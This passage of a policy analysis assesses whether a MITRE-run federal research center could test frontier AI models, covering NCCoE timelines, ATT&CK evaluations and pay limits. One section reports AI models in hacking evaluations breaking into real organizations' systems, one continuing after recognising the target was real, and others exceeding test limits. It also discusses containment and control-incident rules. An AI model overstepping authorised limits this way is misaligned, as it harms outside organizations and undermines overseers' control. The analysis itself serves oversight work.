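- The brochure describes the 180 as organizations in one place and as agreements in another. A company can sign more than one agreement, so there may be fewer than 180 companies. The figure is also not comparable with the 11 companies of 2013, which were long-term partners under a separate program.
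- The Applied Cybersecurity Division reported 54 publications for fiscal 2021 through 2023, or 18 a year. The NCCoE's 250 works out to the same yearly rate since 2012, even though it is only one part of the division. It probably counts drafts or short papers that the division leaves out.
- A product counts as demonstrated if a team used it in an example system. The NCCoE does not certify products, so the 700 is a measure of participation by vendors.

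The division's publications fell from 25 in 2021 to 19 in 2022 and 10 in 2023, while MITRE's spending fell by about a third. Three years of figures for a whole division are weak evidence about MITRE, but they don't suggest that the center was becoming more productive.

The NCCoE's project list is a better measure of finished work. In November 2026, *All Projects* had 63 entries, of which 42 were final, 3 archived and 18 unfinished. At least 6 of the 42 produced something other than a practice guide, such as a community profile, which explains how organizations in one field can apply the Cybersecurity Framework. The center has therefore probably finished between 30 and 36 practice guides.

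MITRE's entire spending through 2025, divided among those 42 projects, comes to between $5 million and $6 million each. MITRE spent less than that per project, since it also maintained the building, worked on unfinished projects and served other agencies. But the total cost of a project includes NIST's staff and the companies' contributions as well.

### How a guide is made

The NCCoE chooses problems that NIST's standards and expertise can help with, then invites companies to join. According to NCCoE's *About the Center*, the companies that sign cooperative research agreements range from some of the largest in the country to small security firms. After the team builds its example system, NIST publishes a draft guide for comment, and the staff revise it.

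The guide to wireless infusion pumps is a good example. These pumps deliver drugs to hospital patients, and an attacker who reached one over the network could steal personal data or change a dose. Five major manufacturers, which had made about 85% of the pumps in use in the United States, contributed equipment and staff. They worked with security companies and engineers from NIST and MITRE.

The team decided to divide the hospital's network into separate zones, so that malicious software elsewhere in the hospital could not reach the pumps or the servers that manage them. It then wrote a guide to setting this up. A version with authors from MITRE and NIST was out by 2017, and the guide is now final.

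The pump project shows that competitors will work together in a lab that NIST directs and MITRE staffs. But outside reviewers found in 2018 that nobody on the team seemed to have experience attacking systems to find their weaknesses, and they recommended such tests for all of the NCCoE's designs. This gap matters because a center for testing AI models would mostly look for weaknesses. The NCCoE has since done some work of this kind, including a public exercise in 2025 in which participants tried to defeat privacy protections for genetic data.

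Its largest recent project was on zero trust, an approach to security in which a network checks every request for access, including requests from inside. By NCCoE's account, 24 vendors took part and the team built 19 example systems. The National Academies panel reviewed the division in 2024, while the project was still under way, and thought the work could do more on old equipment, automation and training for the staff who would install these systems. NIST has since published the final guide.

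The guides include screenshots, the options to choose in each menu and the order in which to click the buttons. This detail makes an example easy to copy, but the instructions can go out of date when a vendor redesigns its product. The panel suggested that the NCCoE also publish configuration files that a computer can run, which would be shorter and easier to check.

### How long projects take

The project list shows the stage each project has reached but not when it got there, so it does not give an average time. The dates that are public suggest that several years is common for a project that involves building something:

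- NIST released a preliminary draft of its guide to 5G mobile networks in February 2021. In November 2026, 69 months later, the project was still reviewing comments. It had published several white papers and built a working test network in the meantime.
- The project on moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers published draft guidance at the end of 2023. Almost three years later it was preparing another draft.
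- The project on mobile driver's licenses was looking for collaborators in mid-2024 and asking for comments on its work in November 2026.
- NIST released a draft on how manufacturers can recover from cyberattacks in May 2026, with comments due on 8 July. The staff were still reviewing the comments more than four months after the deadline.

The NCCoE also tends to finish projects later than it expects. In January 2026 it described six projects as "concluding." By late November it had finished two, on ransomware and on water utilities. It was reviewing comments on the other four, including one on genetic data for which it was supposed to publish two final documents that year.

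These dates make the process look slower than it is for users, because anyone can read and use a draft. They are also weak evidence about MITRE, because companies have to sign agreements and deliver their products, and NIST has to wait for public comments, whoever employs the engineers. But NIST's main argument for an FFRDC in 2013 was speed, and the published dates do not show that it gained much. An AI center that copied the arrangement could expect the contractor to assemble a team quickly but could not count on quick publication, which matters because frontier models can be out of date within a year.

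### Evidence that people use the guides

The Applied Cybersecurity Division reported 624,000 downloads of its publications in fiscal 2021 through 2023, 5.7 million visits to the Cybersecurity Framework website and more than 15,000 event registrations. These figures cover the whole division, not just the center, and the framework is a separate product from the practice guides. Downloads are also a poor measure of adoption, because someone may download a guide and never open it, while a consultant may download it once and use it with fifty clients.

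The National Academies panel called the division's impact measures "inconsistent and somewhat lacking". It objected in particular to relying on downloads and webinar attendance. It also noted that participants in NIST's projects are self-selected, so their opinions may not represent those of the companies NIST wants to reach. The division had presented no plan for finding out whether organizations used its community profiles or whether the profiles helped.

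The panel thought that people undervalued the division's projects, and its members from the private sector stressed how much their businesses relied on NIST's standards and guidance. This is favorable testimony from people who know the field, but most of it concerns NIST's standards in general, and a company can depend heavily on NIST's encryption standards without having read a practice guide. The panel recommended that the division measure the economic benefits to adopters and the reduction in risk where possible.

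There are some more direct signs of use. By 2018, some of the companies in the infusion pump project were applying what they had learned to their own products. Because these companies make most of the country's pumps, this could matter more than hospitals reading the guide. NCCoE also claims that several federal agencies have adopted solutions based on its zero trust examples, but it does not name them or describe what they changed, so the claim is hard to assess.

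Citations in laws and rules would be better evidence. The panel found several such citations for another program in the same division, one that publishes guidance on the security of internet-connected devices. A federal law cites the program's definition of such devices, California protects manufacturers that follow NIST's criteria, and an international standard draws on the program's work. The panel reported nothing similar for the practice guides. The closest example among the projects it listed under the NCCoE was help with the voluntary national guidelines for voting machines, which were the subject of a 2002 law.

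This contrast is partly unfair to the practice guides, because lawmakers can cite a definition or a list of requirements but have little use for instructions on configuring a firewall. Still, the program on connected devices shows that NIST's work can have effects outsiders can trace, and the panel did not mention MITRE contributing to that program.

NIST can also measure adoption when it designs a program to do so. Companies that want to sell encryption products to the government must have them validated against NIST's standards, so NIST knows how many products use each standard. By 2018 it had validated more than 4,400 implementations of its main encryption standard, from 497 companies. The NCCoE's practice guides have no equivalent program. Reviewers recommended in 2018 that the center systematically track what happens to its designs after they leave the lab, but the 2025 review does not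 describe any such system.

The 2018 reviewers found that NIST's Computer Security Division, whose staff is mostly federal, was also better at measuring what it produced than what it achieved, so the lack of evidence does not come from using a contractor. Federal rules limit how agencies may survey the public, which makes it harder for any NIST program to learn who uses its work. These rules would probably cause the same trouble for an AI center run by a contractor unless its sponsor planned for it.

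### What NIST could have done alone

Nobody has estimated what NIST could have produced with the same money but without an FFRDC. Comparing the center with other parts of NIST would be difficult, because they write standards and run programs that do not involve building systems from companies' products.

The FFRDC probably let the NCCoE do more than its federal staff could have done alone. The division's permanent staff stayed about level from 2020 while its budget supported four times as many associates. Without the associates, 46 federal employees could hardly have run 21 projects along with the division's other programs. But this shows only that the NCCoE needed outside labor. It could have obtained some of that labor through ordinary contracts or more guest researchers, as opponents of the FFRDC argued in 2013.

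### The NCCoE's work on AI

The NCCoE's AI projects are the closest thing to a trial of this model in AI. Since the executive order of September 2026, the center's project list has used "SI" instead of "AI". The table compares the projects' status in January and November 2026.

| Project | What it does | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dioptra | Software for testing machine learning models, including attacks and defenses | Under way | Preparing a draft |
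| Cyber AI Profile | Applies the Cybersecurity Framework to the risks of AI | Preliminary draft published | Reviewing comments |
| Identity of AI agents | Studies how an organization can verify what an agent is and what it may do | Being planned | Asking for comments |
| NCCoE Chatbot | Internal pilot to learn about the risks of generative AI | First report published | Reviewing comments |
| Autonomous Vehicle Vision | Builds a dataset and testbed of difficult or deceptive road conditions | Under way | Preparing a draft |

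The list also includes a finished project on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can fool or corrupt AI models. NIST published a classification of these attacks and, in its annual report for 2025, described it as widely cited.

The Cyber AI Profile has moved fairly quickly. By the end of fiscal 2025, NIST had published a concept paper and held a workshop and several working meetings, with thousands of participants in all. NIST then released a preliminary draft, and the NCCoE held another workshop on it in January 2026. Writing the profile requires collecting many people's views and agreeing on a common text, which NIST has done for decades. The work on agents also went from a plan to a public request for comments within the year.

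Of the NCCoE's work, Dioptra is the most relevant to an AI evaluation center. Researchers can use it to attack a model, add a defense and measure the difference. In January 2026 the NCCoE was making it easier to use, adding features to help researchers design experiments and connecting it to outside open-source software. The next planned demonstration of Dioptra involved genetic data. The work is useful experience in building test software, but the NCCoE did not describe any plan to use Dioptra on the most capable commercial models.

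The listed contacts for these projects appear to be NIST employees, and the NCCoE credits the work to the center as a whole, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it MITRE's engineers did. The projects are therefore good evidence that the NCCoE can produce AI guidance and some testing tools under NIST's leadership. They are weak evidence that a contractor could run an evaluation center, because MITRE's part is unclear and none of them has involved testing an unreleased model. The two AI centers that MITRE began running for NIST in 2025 will be better evidence about MITRE, but their main purpose is to get industry to use AI.

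The list of contacts also shows that few federal employees lead the projects. Harold Booth is a contact for three of the five AI projects in the table. Bill Fisher is a contact for the work on agents and for three projects outside AI. The National Academies panel worried that the division was spreading its staff too thin as Congress and the White House gave it new projects. The panel recommended that existing and new projects study AI, and warned that the equipment and staff needed would be expensive. An AI center would need federal project leads too, and the NCCoE may not have many to spare.

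### What the renewal is worth as evidence

NIST has renewed MITRE's contract twice, which is reasonable evidence that NIST is satisfied. Its staff work with MITRE every day and would know if MITRE's engineers were incompetent or its drafts unusable.

The renewals are much weaker evidence that the guides improve security. NIST last renewed the contract in October 2024, a few months after the division presented its work to the panel that found its impact measures lacking, so NIST probably decided without good information about the work's effects. It also had a reason to renew regardless of those effects, since changing operators would have been disruptive.

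### Data that would settle the question

To find out whether the guides have an effect, NIST could ask a random sample of the organizations a guide is for, such as hospitals that use wireless pumps, what they have changed and why. The panel recommended this kind of random selection. It also suggested counting how many companies return for a second project, to see whether they find the work worth their time. Large companies can afford to join projects for the publicity, so a high rate of return among small firms would be more convincing.

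To help determine whether the FFRDC was the right way to produce the guides, NIST could publish the start and finish dates of every project and the hours that federal and MITRE staff spent on each. It should already have most of this information, since MITRE bills for its work order by order. NIST could then run a few new projects with federal staff or ordinary contractors and have outside experts rate the results without knowing who did the work. Even five or six projects of each kind would be better evidence than anything available now, although NIST would have to avoid giving the easier ones to its own staff.

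## Whether the arrangement suits tests of unreleased AI models

The cybersecurity center's engineers mostly work with products that anyone can buy, made by companies that want the attention. A developer that lends out an unreleased AI model risks a finding that delays its launch, and a leak could help its competitors. NIST did not design the NCF for that kind of partner, though some of its practices would still be useful.

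### The two kinds of work compared

| Feature | NCCoE project | Test of an unreleased model | The NCF's way of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Products on sale, with manuals and support | A model that few people outside the developer have used | Partly carries over |
| Company's stake | Publicity | A finding it may not want | Fails |
| Publication | A guide that anyone can read and copy | Results that mostly stay with the developer and officials | Fails |
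| Speed | Often years | Days or weeks | Fails without a standing order |
| Secrecy | Rival companies' engineers share a lab | Rivals must not see each other's models | Needs changing |
| Computing | Ordinary lab equipment | Thousands of long test runs | Needs changing |
| Result | A working example | An estimate of what a model can do | Needs changing |

The center's engineering experience carries over best to model testing. Testers often measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a simulated company network to break into, and MITRE's engineers at the NCCoE regularly build realistic networks from commercial products. But unlike a firewall, which comes with a manual, a new model has capabilities that even its developer does not fully know. In The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, compared testing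 such models to the blind leading the blind. A developer may also keep changing the model during the test, so each finding has to specify the version tested.

The two kinds of work differ most in what companies have at stake. In the NCCoE's standard agreement, NIST states that it does not evaluate a company's products, which probably makes it easier for companies to join. A model test is an evaluation, so the developer would need to sign a quite different agreement. CAISI has such agreements with five developers, but NIST would have to make sure that they also cover a contractor's staff. The FFRDC rules would keep the center from depending on developers' money, but NIST would still have to check MITRE's other business for conflicts of interest. Microsoft, for example, has an agreement with CAISI and has also taken part in product tests that companies pay MITRE to run.

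Publishing practice guides does not suit model tests, because a guide is useful only if it has enough detail for others to repeat the work, and that much detail would spoil the test. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so his company holds back the data from the one it built with CAISSI. NIST has some experience with this. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a NIST testbed, opened in July 2026, that evaluates models on data NIST keeps hidden. MITRE could still publish its general methods and leave out the test questions.

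Keeping unreleased models secret would require a different lab but not a different legal status. An FFRDC is already allowed to see companies' proprietary data, but the NCCoE's practice of having engineers from several companies work together in one lab would not suit unreleased models. Classified tests would require staff with security clearances, whom MITRE's defense center could probably supply more easily than the cybersecurity center. Testers can run most tests over a secured connection to the model, but when a test requires a copy of the weights, a lab built for visitors would be a poor place to keep it.

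Getting enough computing power depends mostly on money. When the developer hosts the model, the testers need only enough machines to run the simulated networks. For open-weight models, they also need someone to run the model, a service CAISI already planned to buy.

The purpose of a test determines what counts as a result. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that the large developers support, distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own tests from those that apply independent methods. To confirm a test, the assessor examines how the developer ran it and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This is close to ordinary engineering review, and MITRE could probably begin it soon. But a tester who only checks the developer's work will tend to miss dangers that the developer didn't think to test for. The Forum would also let developers decide when and how deeply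 to involve outsiders, which benefits its members.

### A model offered three weeks before release

The government has some reason to plan for short deadlines. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, limited the government's early access under the voluntary framework to 30 days. According to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the text had not been released.

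Suppose a developer offers CAISI a model 21 days before release, and CAISI wants MITRE to test the model's hacking ability under the NCF contract. NIST could place a new order through the usual steps, or use a standing task order in which it and MITRE had already agreed on the staff, the kinds of test, the price and the rules for handling models.

The table gives calendar days for each route. All the durations are assumptions except the three days for running the tests, which are based on the typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours that the testing company Irregular gives in *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

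| Step | New order | Standing order |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the request fits the contract | 5 | 1 |
| Write the statement of work and cost estimate | 7 | 0 |
| MITRE prepares its proposal | 10 | 0 |
| Negotiate and sign | 10 | 0 |
| Get access to the model and set up the test | 4 | 4 |
| Agree on the limits of the test with the developer | 2 | 2 |
| Run the tests | 3 | 3 |
| Read the records and repeat doubtful runs | 5 | 5 |
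| Report to CAISSI and hear the developer's reply | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 19 |

With a new order, MITRE would start testing the model 11 days after its release and deliver its findings 29 days after release. Purchasing takes most of the time. Even if NIST completed every purchasing step in half the time, the findings would arrive 13 days after release. Testing takes 18 days in this example, so NIST would have to finish purchasing in three days to have the findings by the release date.

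The assumed 32 days for purchasing may be too short. CAISI's plan to buy computing for open-weight models allowed up to 16 weeks between companies' replies to its first notice and a contract. That purchase involved choosing among companies, which NIST can skip with MITRE. But if another agency wanted the test, it would also need an interagency agreement with NIST, which would add more time.

Work under the standing order would finish with two days to spare, which leaves little room for a second model in the same week or for a developer that replaces the model halfway through. Under the May draft's 90 days, even a new order would have left enough time. With only 14 days, a contractor under the standing order would finish late on these assumptions, and so would CAISI's own staff, who would need about the same 18 days for the work itself. Once a standing order is in place, a contractor is therefore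 hardly slower than a government office.

NIST would have to describe the work in the order loosely enough to cover models that do not exist yet, and pay MITRE to keep a team ready between models. This comes close to the open-ended arrangement that the Professional Services Council objected to in 2013. If CAISI wanted a new kind of test, such as one on biology, the contracting officer would probably have to change the order. Developers would also have to accept MITRE's staff in advance, because settling the matter with a developer's lawyers once a model was ready could take longer than all the other steps.

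### MITRE's tests of security software

MITRE has more experience testing companies' products than the NCCoE's work suggests, but it gained most of that experience outside the NCF contract. Since 2019 it has run the ATT&CK Evaluations, which test how well security software notices and stops an attack. MITRE started them because existing product tests used different methods, which made their results hard to compare.

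Each year the team picks one or more real hacking groups, studies public reports of how they work, and uses CALDERA to reproduce their attacks against each company's product. Lex Crumpton, a MITRE engineer, said in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that MITRE builds the test environment itself. The companies receive a document on the test's scope but do not know which techniques the testers will choose. In 2025 the scenarios were a criminal gang's attack, partly on cloud systems, and an espionage campaign modeled on Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored group.

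The companies pay for the tests of their products. MITRE described one round as "paid for by the vendors", and Help Net Security's *MITRE Engenuity to assess commercial cybersecurity products' ability to detect threats* reported the same of another. MITRE publishes the methods and results but gives no scores or rankings. *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, from MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE affiliate that ran the program, calls the tests "a collaborative experience" rather than a competitive analysis.

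The lack of official rankings has not stopped companies from competing over the results in their marketing. Palo Alto Networks claimed to have detected 100% of the techniques in each of two rounds. SecurityWeek quoted a warning that a vendor claiming 100% is probably showing only flattering results, using unrealistic settings or treating a learning exercise as a contest. An AI center that did not rank products would have the same difficulty with developers that chose which findings to mention.

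Three of the largest participants skipped the 2025 round. Microsoft announced its decision in June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to concentrate on their own products, though SentinelOne (2025) still praised the evaluations as having set the standard. According to Techzine, the number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

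Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, gave other reasons for the withdrawals in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). He said that taking part requires a lot of staff time, and that MITRE makes the test harder every year and may have gone too far. MITRE had also let an annual forum lapse in which companies helped set the test's aims, and Clancy said it would return for 2026. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike called the evaluations "vendor theater". CrowdStrike took part in 2025, so he was not excusing an absence that year, though the company had skipped the 2024 round.

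The evaluations are good evidence that MITRE, with only 12 to 15 people, can test rival companies' products with one method and publish the results. They give less reason to expect that companies will keep taking part voluntarily. Clancy's account suggests that some stopped participating because the test became harder, although the number of participants was already falling before 2025. An AI developer might find it more embarrassing to leave a government program than a commercial one, but it would be free to leave because the executive order rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance.

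MITRE would also have to report results differently. Clancy said that people should not compare one year's evaluations with another's, because the attacks differ so much. Officials need that comparison for AI models, because the executive order asks agencies to set a threshold of hacking ability above which the director of the National Security Agency designates a model a "covered frontier model". A tester that refuses to say which models are more capable cannot help with that decision. However, MITRE's refusal to rank is a policy for its commercial program, and NIST could order a different one.

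### When a contractor's tests reached real companies

In 2026, AI models that the private company Irregular was testing broke into the systems of real organizations. Irregular is based in Tel Aviv, has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million from investors. Developers hire it to test how well their unreleased models can hack. The tests are supposed to run in simulated networks, but some of Irregular's machines had a working internet connection that the developers did not know about.

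*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's part in the incidents. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The few that reached real systems generally treated those systems as part of the exercise. In one test, Irregular had invented a company name that turned out to match a real website. Some models attacked the website and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The models used basic techniques, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them was trying to escape. But one older model continued after recognizing that its target was real.

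Neither the contractor, Irregular, nor its customers noticed the problem for about three months after the earliest of Anthropic's incidents, in April. Anthropic checked its records on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident, the attack on Hugging Face, two days earlier. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July.

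The public learned of the incidents more slowly. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, and OpenAI and Meta followed in early August. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026) argued in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the story was more about one badly managed supplier than about four developers losing control of their models.

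Irregular's account is mostly right but slightly oversimplified. Irregular traced the disclosures to one issue in "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic described three incidents in three different scenarios. Unintended internet access seems to have been the common fault, and the unlucky company name explains only some of the damage.

No one was clearly responsible for the tests as a whole. Anthropic's instructions told the models they were offline, but the machines Irregular set up were online. Either company could have checked, and Anthropic acknowledged that closer monitoring on either side might have caught the problem. It said it would fix its procedures "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is sensible, but it is one company's choice, and Martin's report listed legal liability among the questions still open in August.

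A federal test run by a contractor would involve three parties, the developer, NIST and MITRE, so they would be more likely to miss one another's assumptions. Limits on supervising a contractor's staff would make this worse, because NIST's officials may not know how MITRE's engineers have set up a machine. NIST could address this by writing containment terms into the order. MITRE would have to confirm in writing before every run which connections were open, and a named NIST official could stop the test. The contract would also have to set out who pays if a model damages someone else's systems. Whatever its terms, the public and Congress would probably hold NIST responsible, since it would have chosen the contractor and approved the work.

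In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and testing. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the practices include sending a test's internet traffic through a monitored gateway, expecting AI agents to find any misconfiguration, and starting the test only when the organization's leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment. A NIST order to MITRE would need to specify whose leadership must be satisfied.

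The practices also define a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break the limits its operator has set. In the Irregular cases, the developers had told the models to attack, though not to attack real companies, so a contractor could argue that a similar event was not a control incident and need not be reported as one. NIST could prevent this argument by requiring MITRE to report any contact with an outside system.

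### What defenders of a contractor-run center can reply

Defenders can point out that government testers make mistakes too. In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was running its own hacking tests, with internet access deliberately turned on to let the models download tools, but it had not clearly told the models how they could use that access. It identified 19 cases where models went beyond the limits of the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that its Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's testing.

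The British institute found its problem within three days and contained it about an hour later, while Irregular's went unnoticed for months. This favors the government office only slightly, because the institute knew its machines were online and had reason to watch their traffic, while Irregular thought it had no traffic to watch. Irregular is also a young company that depends on developers for its business, unlike an FFRDC. Two cases cannot show whether public or private testers are more careful.

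The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) is mainly concerned with independence. It objects that the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would therefore designate existing FFRDCs to assess the government's evaluation standards, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. The proposal acknowledges that this would take more time and money but considers both manageable because the centers already have contracts, staff and secure facilities.

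Checking the government's methods suits an FFRDC better than running every test would, because the center can work between releases, without a three-week deadline, and needs unreleased models less often. But the proposal's four examples include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and not the FFRDC that NIST sponsors. If the proposal is right about which centers have the relevant experience, the case for using an FFRDC in AI testing may be stronger than the case for using NIST's.

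Defenders of the cybersecurity center can answer that NIST could also draw on MITRE staff outside the Rockville team. MITRE has more than 130 experts working on ATT&CK, whose job includes imitating attackers. An order could require MITRE to assign some of them, which would fill the gap that reviewers noticed in the infusion pump team. Supporters of a new laboratory can answer most of the comparison above by saying that they would not copy the NCCoE's projects. Their plan would give NAIL rapid-response staff from the start, and staff with security clearances where the work required it.

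### A pilot

NIST could test these replies with a one-year standing order for MITRE to measure the hacking ability of six to eight models. Half would be open-weight models, which MITRE could start on as soon as they came out, and half would be unreleased models from developers that volunteered. CAISI's staff would test the same models separately, and neither team would see the other's results until both had reported. Where the results differed, outside experts would read the full records to see which team had made the mistake.

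NIST should time both teams from the day a developer offers a model to the day the report arrives. It should also ask all five developers with CAISSI agreements whether they would admit MITRE's staff. If most refused, the center could not do its job.

Containment is harder to measure because accidents are rare. Anthropic found accidents in 6 of 141,006 runs. At that rate, if every run carried the same independent risk, a pilot of 10,000 runs would have only about a one in three chance of producing at least one accident, so a clean record would be weak evidence of good containment. Inspectors could instead secretly leave open a connection from each team's test network to a decoy server they control, and record how long the team takes to notice.

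NIST would need to set the passing marks before the pilot began, because officials tend to judge a project favorably after spending a year on it. MITRE might reasonably be required to deliver a report within three weeks for at least three quarters of the models, lose no serious disagreement with CAISSI that the outside experts decide, and find the decoy within a day. CAISSI's staff should have to meet the same marks. If both teams missed the decoy, neither would be ready to test the most capable models.

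## Whether a contractor-run center would ease hiring and funding

NAIL's supporters mainly argue that a contractor could hire people the government cannot. They are partly right, because an FFRDC could pay many more people above federal salaries, but it still could not match the AI companies' best offers. After what happened to MITRE in 2025, it is harder to argue that its funding would also be steadier.

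### The pay claim and the federal limits

According to the NAIL paper from the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs at AI companies often receive total compensation worth twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The paper gives no dollar figures and doesn't name the cap, which is probably the limit on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal office workers. That limit is $197,200 in the Washington area for 2026, according to the Office of Personnel Management. Twice that is about $394,000, and five times is $986,000.

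Total compensation usually includes company stock, while the federal figure covers only salary, not a pension. This makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, but not nearly enough to change the conclusion. For new PhDs, the comparison understates the gap because they do not start at the federal salary cap. They typically start federal research jobs around grade 12, which begins at $102,415 in Washington, about a quarter of $394,000.

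Since the late 1980s, NIST has had its own pay system, which replaces the General Schedule's 15 grades with a few broad bands. Managers have more freedom to set pay within a band, but the highest figure on NIST's 2026 chart for scientists and engineers is the same $197,200.

NIST has two ways to pay a permanent scientist more. One is a senior scientific post, which pays up to $228,000 in agencies whose appraisal system OPM has certified and $209,600 in the others, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST*. The other is a power that Congress created in 2022 for "critical technical experts". Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the Commerce Department can appoint these experts without following the usual laws on hiring and job classification, and can pay them up to the Vice President's official salary, roughly $290,000 in 2026. The same law sets the NIST director's pay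 at a rate that OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* lists as $209,600, so these experts can earn about $80,000 more than the director.

This power addresses much of the complaint about slow hiring and low pay, but it covers only 15 people across NIST and expires in August 2027. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, a Senate bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would raise the limit to 30 people and extend the power through 2035, according to the text from the Senate Commerce Committee. The CAISI+ memo calls for 80 to 150 technical staff, so 30 places would cover at most three eighths of them, even if no other part of NIST used any.

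NIST can also hire consultants by the day. Its standard rates for 2026 go up to about $630 a day, and managers can justify paying more to match someone's private salary. This might suit an academic who helps with one test, but a testing office needs most of its staff full-time.

### What a contractor could pay

MITRE's employees are not on a federal pay scale, but the law limits how much of each employee's pay a contractor can charge to the government. The limit was $671,000 for 2025 and rises each year with a government index of wages. It covers salary, bonuses, deferred pay and some pension contributions, and an agency head can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. A contractor may pay more out of its own money, but a nonprofit that relies on fixed fees has little money for this. Officials can also refuse to reimburse pay they consider unreasonable.

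An FFRDC could match a typical offer to a new PhD, which no ordinary federal job can do. It could pay a senior researcher at most about two thirds of $986,000.

FFRDCs pay less than they are allowed to. The Software Engineering Institute spends a total of about $186,000 per employee, so its average salary must be well below the top federal salary. The average doesn't show how much the best-paid researchers earn, but a laboratory that paid its AI staff $400,000 would be departing from normal FFRDC practice in a way its other engineers would notice.

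MITRE's Mark Peters told ExecutiveBiz that agencies face "real financial and structural constraints" in attracting specialists and that FFRDCs can hire and retain them. He gave no figures, and the fields he named were cybersecurity, data science, systems engineering and operational technology (the computers that control machinery). MITRE's ability to recruit in those fields is only modest evidence that it could recruit people who build and test frontier models.

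### The cost of one senior evaluator

Suppose a center wants to hire an experienced evaluator who could earn $986,000 at an AI company. In the table, benefits add 30% to salary, overhead such as managers and offices adds 40% to the sum of salary and benefits, and a contractor's fee adds 3% to the total. These rates are illustrative and do not come from NIST or MITRE.

| Employer | Salary | Share of company pay | Yearly cost to the government |
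|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, ordinary scale | $197,200 | 20% | $359,000 |
| NIST, critical technical expert | $290,000 | 29% | $528,000 |
| FFRDC, same salary | $290,000 | 29% | $544,000 |
| FFRDC, higher offer | $450,000 | 46% | $844,000 |

At the same salary, the FFRDC costs slightly more because of the fee. The difference would probably be larger in practice, since NIST would also need its own staff to oversee the contractor. The higher offer costs the government $316,000 a year more than the special federal post. It is less than half of what the company pays.

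The FFRDC helps only if the evaluator would refuse a job at 29% of the company's pay but accept one at 46%. Some people would take either job because they want to work on public problems, and others would take neither. Nobody seems to have estimated how many would accept only the higher offer. The case for an FFRDC is stronger for junior staff, who would fill most of the jobs. An FFRDC paying a new PhD $300,000 would offer three quarters of the company's figure, while NIST would offer one quarter.

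The data on cost per person is poor. MITRE's 2019 bills for running the NCCoE's building and operations come to about $300,000 per full-time worker. With the rates assumed above, a federal engineer in the middle of grade 14, earning $163,104 in 2026, would cost about $297,000. The MITRE figure is seven years older, which makes MITRE look cheaper than it is, but it also includes building services, which make it look more expensive. On this evidence, neither arrangement is obviously much cheaper.

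Pay is also a smaller part of the cost of AI testing than the debate suggests. The Federation of American Scientists memo's budget for CAISI+ works out to between $840,000 and $1 million a year per technical employee, including computing, security and support staff. Raising the pay of 100 of those employees by $100,000 each would cost about $13 million with benefits, less than a fifth of the memo's lowest budget. If Congress were willing to fund an office of that size, it could also afford to pay the staff better without an FFRDC, although it would have to change the pay laws.

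### Hiring problems that have nothing to do with salary

ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI was still recruiting AI experts in December 2025. By 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, including one for cybersecurity and one for chemistry and biology, but none was hiring. CAISSI's budget is small, so it may have no money for more people. If so, higher pay limits would not help, and a contractor would need money for staff too.

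Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. This is the usual explanation for the government's trouble hiring them. The government also lost AI experts in 2025 whom it had hired in a recruitment drive under President Biden, according to Government Executive (2025), citing TIME. An FFRDC might have kept some of them, since their jobs would not have been in the civil service.

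During the hiring freeze that began in January 2025, agencies could in principle still place orders with an FFRDC, but the president's memorandum barred them from using contractors to get around the freeze. NIST placed its two AI orders with MITRE that autumn anyway. It evidently found buying a year of a contractor's work easier than hiring a comparable number of permanent employees. This is better evidence of the FFRDC's flexibility than the argument about salaries.

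A contractor could also employ foreign researchers on unclassified work, whereas CAISSI hires only US citizens. The NAIL paper does not mention this difference, but it could matter a good deal because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign. Developers and officials might still object to foreign staff working on unreleased models.

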